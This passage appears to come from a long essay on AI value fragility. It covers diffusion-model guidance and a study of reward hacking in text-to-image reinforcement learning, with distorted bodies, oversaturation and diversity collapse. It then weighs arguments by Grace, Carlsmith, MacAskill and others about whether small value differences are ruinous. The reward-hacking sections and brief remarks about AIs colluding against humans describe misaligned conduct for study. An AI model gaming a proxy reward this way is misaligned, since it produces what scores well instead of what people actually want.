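where s sets the strength of the guidance. This is the exponential rule from the railway junction, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the score and s in place of k. At s = 1, an image that the classifier rates at 0.99 gains only 10% relative to one rated at 0.90. At s = 100 it gains a factor of nearly 14,000, so a small mistake by the classifier can dominate the result.

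*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) finds that guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier gives better images than guiding it with an ordinary one. In the exchange about faces, a defender of the analogy acknowledged that when diffusion models are used for planning, giving the score more influence produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. Guidance therefore lets a developer choose a point on a scale between sampling and maximizing.

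### Generators tuned on learned rewards

One participant in the 2022 exchange predicted that if developers stopped training a discriminator but kept training the generator against it, the generator would start producing strange, inhuman images. Developers now do something very similar when they use reinforcement learning to raise a finished image generator's score on a fixed reward model, which might predict human preferences or check that the picture matches the request.

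In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned a small generator called Janus-Pro on several such rewards. HPS is a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. GDino uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present. ORM is an image-reading language model that judges whether the picture fits the request.

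Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured, often at the expense of others. Tuning on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched the request less closely, and its measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Tuning on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes with the right objects in the middle, but lowered scores for beauty and human preference. Combining HPS with GDino made training steadier but removed neither bias.

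Under every reward, the generator also produced distorted objects, duplicated limbs and blended bodies, including a person with a bear's head. Grace didn't find errors of this kind in generated faces. Some of them may not come from the tuning, since Janus-Pro had a low score for realism before it was tuned. But the rewards did little to discourage them. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture was visibly distorted, and checked which one each reward model scored higher. They then used about 200 labelled examples to build an additional reward that penalizes distortions. It scored the undistorted picture higher in 80% of pairs.

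| Reward | How often it preferred the undistorted picture (ties count as half) | Realism after tuning | Realism with the distortion penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 53% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GDino | 58% | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| ORM | 56% | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Choosing at random would get 50% in the second column. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, so it usually missed the difference. The preference model and the object detector had both learned from large amounts of data, but neither had learned to tell reliably when a body was put together wrongly. The attribute was missing from what the models learned, rather than from a list written by a programmer.

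The realism scores come from a separate benchmark on which the untuned generator scored 0.36, so tuning on the flawed rewards still made the pictures more realistic on average. *GARDO* (2025) defines reward hacking as occurring when the system that best optimizes the proxy does worse on the true reward than the untuned system, so visible faults alone don't qualify. The benchmark results don't meet that standard, but further optimization can. For example, *GARDO* describes tuning on a reward for legible text that raises the reward but lowers the picture's overall quality.

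Other researchers report different effects of too much tuning. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows a generator that, by step 780, had begun inserting people into pictures where they didn't belong and drifting towards a cartoon style. According to *NormGuard* (2026), rewards that predict human preferences can lead to oversharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting.

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes *semantic collapse*, in which the content becomes unrecognizable, from *diversity collapse*, in which the pictures become too similar. Diversity collapse is easy to explain when the reward scores one picture at a time. If picture A scores 0.90 and picture B scores 0.89, the average reward is highest when the generator always makes A. The hundredth copy of A scores as high as the first, even though it is worth less. This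 is a real case of the repetition that worried Yudkowsky, and it occurs in generators that had learned to make a wide variety of pictures in their original training.

Developers can delay or reduce these failures by stopping training early, although *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that this leaves the cause in place. They can also penalize divergence from the original generator, limit the size of each update, or mix in some of the original training. All three methods delayed hacking in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. NormGuard also lists work that reduced hacking by using a larger reward model, which is consistent with the evidence from language models.

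Better rewards also help, as the last column of the table shows. But the distortion penalty is itself a learned proxy, and it ranked the distorted picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS improved realism but lowered the beauty score from 0.61 to 0.55. In August 2026, *PAST* (2026) still described reward hacking in diffusion models as unresolved and proposed another remedy.

### What an optimizing agent would need

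Face generators show that a learner can pick up a complicated concept from examples without anyone listing its parts. This answers the worry that machine learning will leave out boredom, as a person writing down human values might. It also gives some support to the continuity argument's premise that training can bring an objective close to its target, at least where the data are good and people can recognize mistakes.

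How much more the face generator example shows depends on how the AI chooses its actions. If the AI produces plans like those of thoughtful people, the comparison is fairly direct, and the main concerns are the quality of the examples it learns from and the rate of rare failures. Such a system can still improve on typical human plans by generating several and picking the best. This method, called best-of-n sampling, limits how much more likely any bad plan becomes.

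If an AI instead searches for the plan that scores highest on its learned values, convincing samples are the wrong evidence. The analogy would then need a learned score for faces where the highest-scoring image a powerful search could find was still a good face. The robust classifiers come closest, but only when the search stays within a limited distance of a suitable seed. An AI's values would also have to pass this test for plans whose results people can't easily judge.

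Sampling alone has not been enough even for pictures. Developers could already generate typical images, but they began tuning generators on rewards to get images that people would like better. They can tell when to stop tuning partly by looking at the results, because flaws such as a duplicated limb are easy to see.

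## Whether differences among humans show that small differences are safe

Face generators are one source of evidence about nearly right values, and people are another. No two people have exactly the same values, yet few of us think that the future would be worthless if somebody else's values shaped it. This suggests an argument against value fragility:

1. People's values would still differ slightly after they had thought them through.
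2. If slight differences in values were always ruinous, a future shaped by another person's values would be ruinous by your own.
3. Such a future would not be ruinous.
4. So slight differences are not always ruinous.

The conclusion applies only to the kind of difference that exists between people. An AI's errors might be just as small by some measure but of a different kind.

### Grace's comparison with other people

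Grace doesn't need the third premise, because she only compares an AI's future with one shaped by other humans. Someone who thinks other people would ruin the future can accept this comparison.

She also gives a reason to expect an AI's errors to be about as large as the differences between people. If people learn their values largely from examples, those differences come from a process similar to machine learning. But people also have similar bodies, genes and brains, which an AI lacks, and these may keep their values more alike than the examples alone would.

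Grace makes an exception for people who lose a small share of the future that they value far more than the rest. This exception matters only if value is extremely fragile. Suppose you expect to control one eight-billionth of all resources, and value is proportional to resources. If resources used by other people are worth 1% as much to you as the same amount used by you, your share adds only about one part in 80 million to the total value. If they are worth a trillionth as much, your share is worth 125 times everything else. Losing your share to an AI would be a disaster in that case, even if the AI's values were as close to yours as other people's are.

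One person could reach different values by reflecting in different ways, and this variation is harder to dismiss. An AI with slightly wrong values could have exactly the values you would have reached if you had reflected differently, so calling them ruinous would mean rejecting one of your own possible conclusions. However, this argument defends only errors that reflection could also produce. It is hard to imagine, for example, how reflection would lead a warehouse owner to care about reassuring footage instead of the goods.

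### Whether people disagree in a harmless way

Jenner and Treutlein make a similar point about Grace's examples. They think people's values differ in the way that a proxy with a small uniform error differs from the true utility. They presume that all humans would dislike a world of tampered sensors if they knew what was going on.

Suppose two people's scores for every possible outcome are within 0.05 of each other. If either one decides, the other loses at most 0.1. On a test of ordinary cases, a reward model like the one in the warehouse example could seem to match one person's scores more closely than the other person's scores do, but optimizing it could still lose nearly everything.

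Their claim is plausible for tampering, but less so for everything an advanced civilization could do. Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people would accept a future spent in experience machines, which provide wonderful experiences without contact with reality. Yudkowsky thinks losing this contact could destroy the value of the future. If both sides kept these views after reflection, one might score such a future near 1 and the other near 0. The uniform error between two people can therefore be large even if they agree about almost everything they will ever face.

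### Carlsmith's deeper atheism

Carlsmith questions whether the differences between people's values are harmless. The best theoretical argument for value fragility, extremal Goodhart, sets no minimum on how much two sets of values must differ for it to apply, so he asks how many humans it applies to along with the AIs. His title, *An even deeper atheism*, refers to distrusting every heart but one's own, which goes further than Yudkowsky, who has some trust in human hearts.

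Some of his examples are people who have a lot in common. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They often think alike and read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarian's ideal is a universe full of bliss and the negative utilitarian's is an empty universe. Classical utilitarians might also split into factions over which pleasure is best. Egoists are the simplest example, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

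Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of interconnected parts, whose final goals depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith observes that this is also a fair description of human minds.

Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that even your future self's values would lead to a bad future, because reading a book or falling in love changes your values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He expects that many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted paperclips. He takes the absurdity as a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind it, such as the claim that some agent will optimize the future extremely hard. He also suggests that if the differences between people's values turn out to be harmless, this could help us judge which differences in an AI's values would be harmless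 too.

One could avoid the conclusion by supposing that people would converge on nearly the same values after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt it. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experience is best and what physical structure produces it most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, nothing pushes them towards the same answer. If there are, the truth might be so alien that people who learned it wouldn't want to act on it. These doubts strengthen the first premise of the argument from human differences but weaken the third.

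### What ordinary life can tell us

Most people's confidence in the third premise comes from living among others whose power is limited. The value fragility argument is about agents powerful enough to rearrange a galaxy to suit their own values, and nobody has experience with such an agent.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on why agreement about everyday cases might mislead us. People developed their moral systems to fit the same familiar cases, so the systems mostly agree on those cases. For example, utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. Alexander suggests that at the extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality might have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

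Forethought adds that some agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up plural marriage in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Another reason is that people have done little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who start from the same spot and are still close together after 10 metres, but may not be after 100 miles. If two walkers' directions differ by 5°, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres and nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles.

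Ordinary life is therefore weak evidence about whether another person's ideal future would be good or bad by your standards. This reply weakens Grace's comparison less than it weakens the general argument, because humans who kept control of advanced AI could also optimize the future very hard. To reject her comparison, one would have to think that these humans would use that power more gently than an AI would, or that their values would stay closer to each other than an AI's values are to theirs.

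### A wonderful future that loses most of the value

The third premise may be true if "ruinous" means catastrophic and false if it means far from the best possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that near-best futures are a narrow target, which a civilization could easily miss even if everyone in it were happy.

They begin with the present, in which technology has made people far richer but humans also keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery on farms. That suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views see different catastrophes, such as abortion, extreme inequality or the loss of religious faith. On most of these views, the world has fallen far short of what it could have achieved.

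People in a rich and peaceful future could make less visible mistakes. Their population might be far too small, or too large. They might give digital minds no rights, or give them votes and let their growing numbers take over politics. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable views. Those who were never born can't complain, so people might not notice the loss.

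Their more systematic argument compares ways in which value could depend on resources. They call a moral view *fussy* if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely, say less than 1%, without a serious effort to find and promote the best outcome. They call a view *easygoing* to the extent that such futures are more likely.

| Form of the value function | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
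| Value grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Using most of the resources within reach for almost exactly the best purpose |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Nearly the same |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, and good and bad things count separately | Almost no bad things anywhere |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, and bad things are first subtracted from good ones | A clear surplus of good over bad |

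On the first view, scale alone makes it hard to achieve most of the possible value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of that value. A civilization would also have to put its resources to the right use, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to be far better than almost all others. As partial support, they cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but this is weak evidence about what a future civilization could create.

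A limit on the value of the whole universe barely changes this. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilizations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to the resources used well. Using half the available resources well would still achieve only about half of what humanity could add.

The two remaining views differ in how they treat small amounts of evil. Let x units of good be worth x/(1 + x), where one unit is the good in a happy civilization around one star. One unit is then worth 0.5, and no amount is worth more than 1. Suppose a civilization fills 10²² star systems, and all are happy except two, where the misery is as intense as the happiness elsewhere. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the total is about 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, so the future isn't mostly great. If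 we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the total is almost exactly 1.

This makes the last view the only easygoing one in the table, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness would cancel to zero, and adding one happy civilization around one star would raise the total to 0.5. Views that limit only humanity's contribution can also rank one option above another that gives a better chance of reaching every level of total value.

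### Objections to the narrow target

Most people's intuitions conflict with the fussy views. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, describes a choice between a guaranteed happy world of a hundred billion people and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Intuitively, the guaranteed world seems much better, as the summary acknowledges. But if that world has less than a tenth of the best future's value, the gamble is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition is mistaken. A critic could just as well conclude that value doesn't grow in proportion to resources.

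Someone unsure which view is right might average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the happy world is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Someone equally confident in all three would get an average of about 0.53, which would make the happy world mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method assumes the best future matters equally on every view. When astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the method would have required people to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices of a fixed size. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more influence, though they consider the question very difficult.

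Other objections concern their model of value as a product of independent factors between 0 and 1. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to leave out futures of negative value, which are easy to imagine. It also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. If each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, just 66 factors bring the average down to about 10⁻²⁰. The result therefore depends heavily on how many factors value is divided into.

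The average also depends on whether the factors are independent. For five independent factors it is only about 3%, but if all five always take the same value, because a civilization's wisdom determines how well it does on all of them, the average is 1/6, or about 17%. The true average is probably somewhere in between.

Forethought's *Better Futures*, which collects the whole series, acknowledges another possible weakness. Even a classical utilitarian might not aim to maximize the finite value of the resources within reach, and extra resources could matter less and less for some other aims.

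Readers could also misread the percentages. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value.

This explains how a slight difference in values could be survivable and still lead to the loss of most of the achievable value. Suppose two people agree that only happiness matters but disagree about which experience is best, and each values the other's preferred experience at 1% of their own. If one of them decides how to use 20 billion galaxies, the result is as good, by the other's values, as 200 million galaxies used perfectly. That is a loss of 99% of the possible value, though hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. If there were a low enough limit on how much value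 humanity could add, the same disagreement might lose almost none of it.

The example doesn't conflict with the 2ε bound. If each person assigns a value of 1 to their own ideal future, the values the two people assign to either of those futures differ by 0.99, so only the descriptions of their values are close.

### Sharing power among slightly different agents

The argument so far assumes that one set of values controls everything. Carlsmith points out that people have never relied on shared values alone to live together. They also rely on laws, incentives and checks on power, so they rarely have to find out what a neighbour would do with control over everything.

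Whether dividing power improves the outcome depends on how value increases with resources. Suppose you and 99 other agents each control 1% of all resources, and you consider the others' projects worthless. If value is proportional to resources, you get 1% of the possible value. A lottery that made one of the 100 a dictator would give you the same expected value, because you would have a 1% chance of getting everything. But if a share s of the resources is worth s/(s + 0.001) to you, your 1% share gives you about 91% of the possible value for certain, while the lottery gives you 1% in expectation.

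If none of the 100 agents has values like yours, dividing power among them may not help much by itself. Carlsmith imagines a world of AIs that want different office supplies, such as staples and thumbtacks. This might be better than a world with only one of these AIs, but he doubts it would be much better, and the humans might still be dead. In his view, agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but they don't have to rule.

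A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay argues that such worries can prove too much, because if adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for you, ordinary population growth would too. Every new person reduces your share of power, but the reader doubts that a world of 800 million people would be better for any of us than one of 8 billion. The reader allows that AIs could be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Population growth is reassuring partly because people benefit from one another's work, but very capable AIs might not need ours.

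Trade could improve on a simple division. Forethought describes a majority who would be satisfied with a happy civilization in the Milky Way and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both get almost everything they want. Groups can also create hybrid goods. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both.

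Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. A small difference in values doesn't guarantee an easy compromise, and can even make one harder to reach. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could probably each gain more from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other, because nothing counts as worshipping both gods at once.

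Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over resources. If suffering counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of happiness, and agents spend 1% of all resources carrying out such threats, the harm slightly outweighs all the good the other 99% could do. Forethought thinks it could be worth giving up a lot to prevent threats of this kind.

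MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade led him to raise his estimate to 5% to 10%.

Any such gains require people with good values to have something to bargain with. Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, they are less likely to include anyone with the best values, and that even a democratic majority could ban what a minority values most. Yudkowsky expects a more extreme imbalance, in which AIs could make deals with one another but humans would be too weak to be included.
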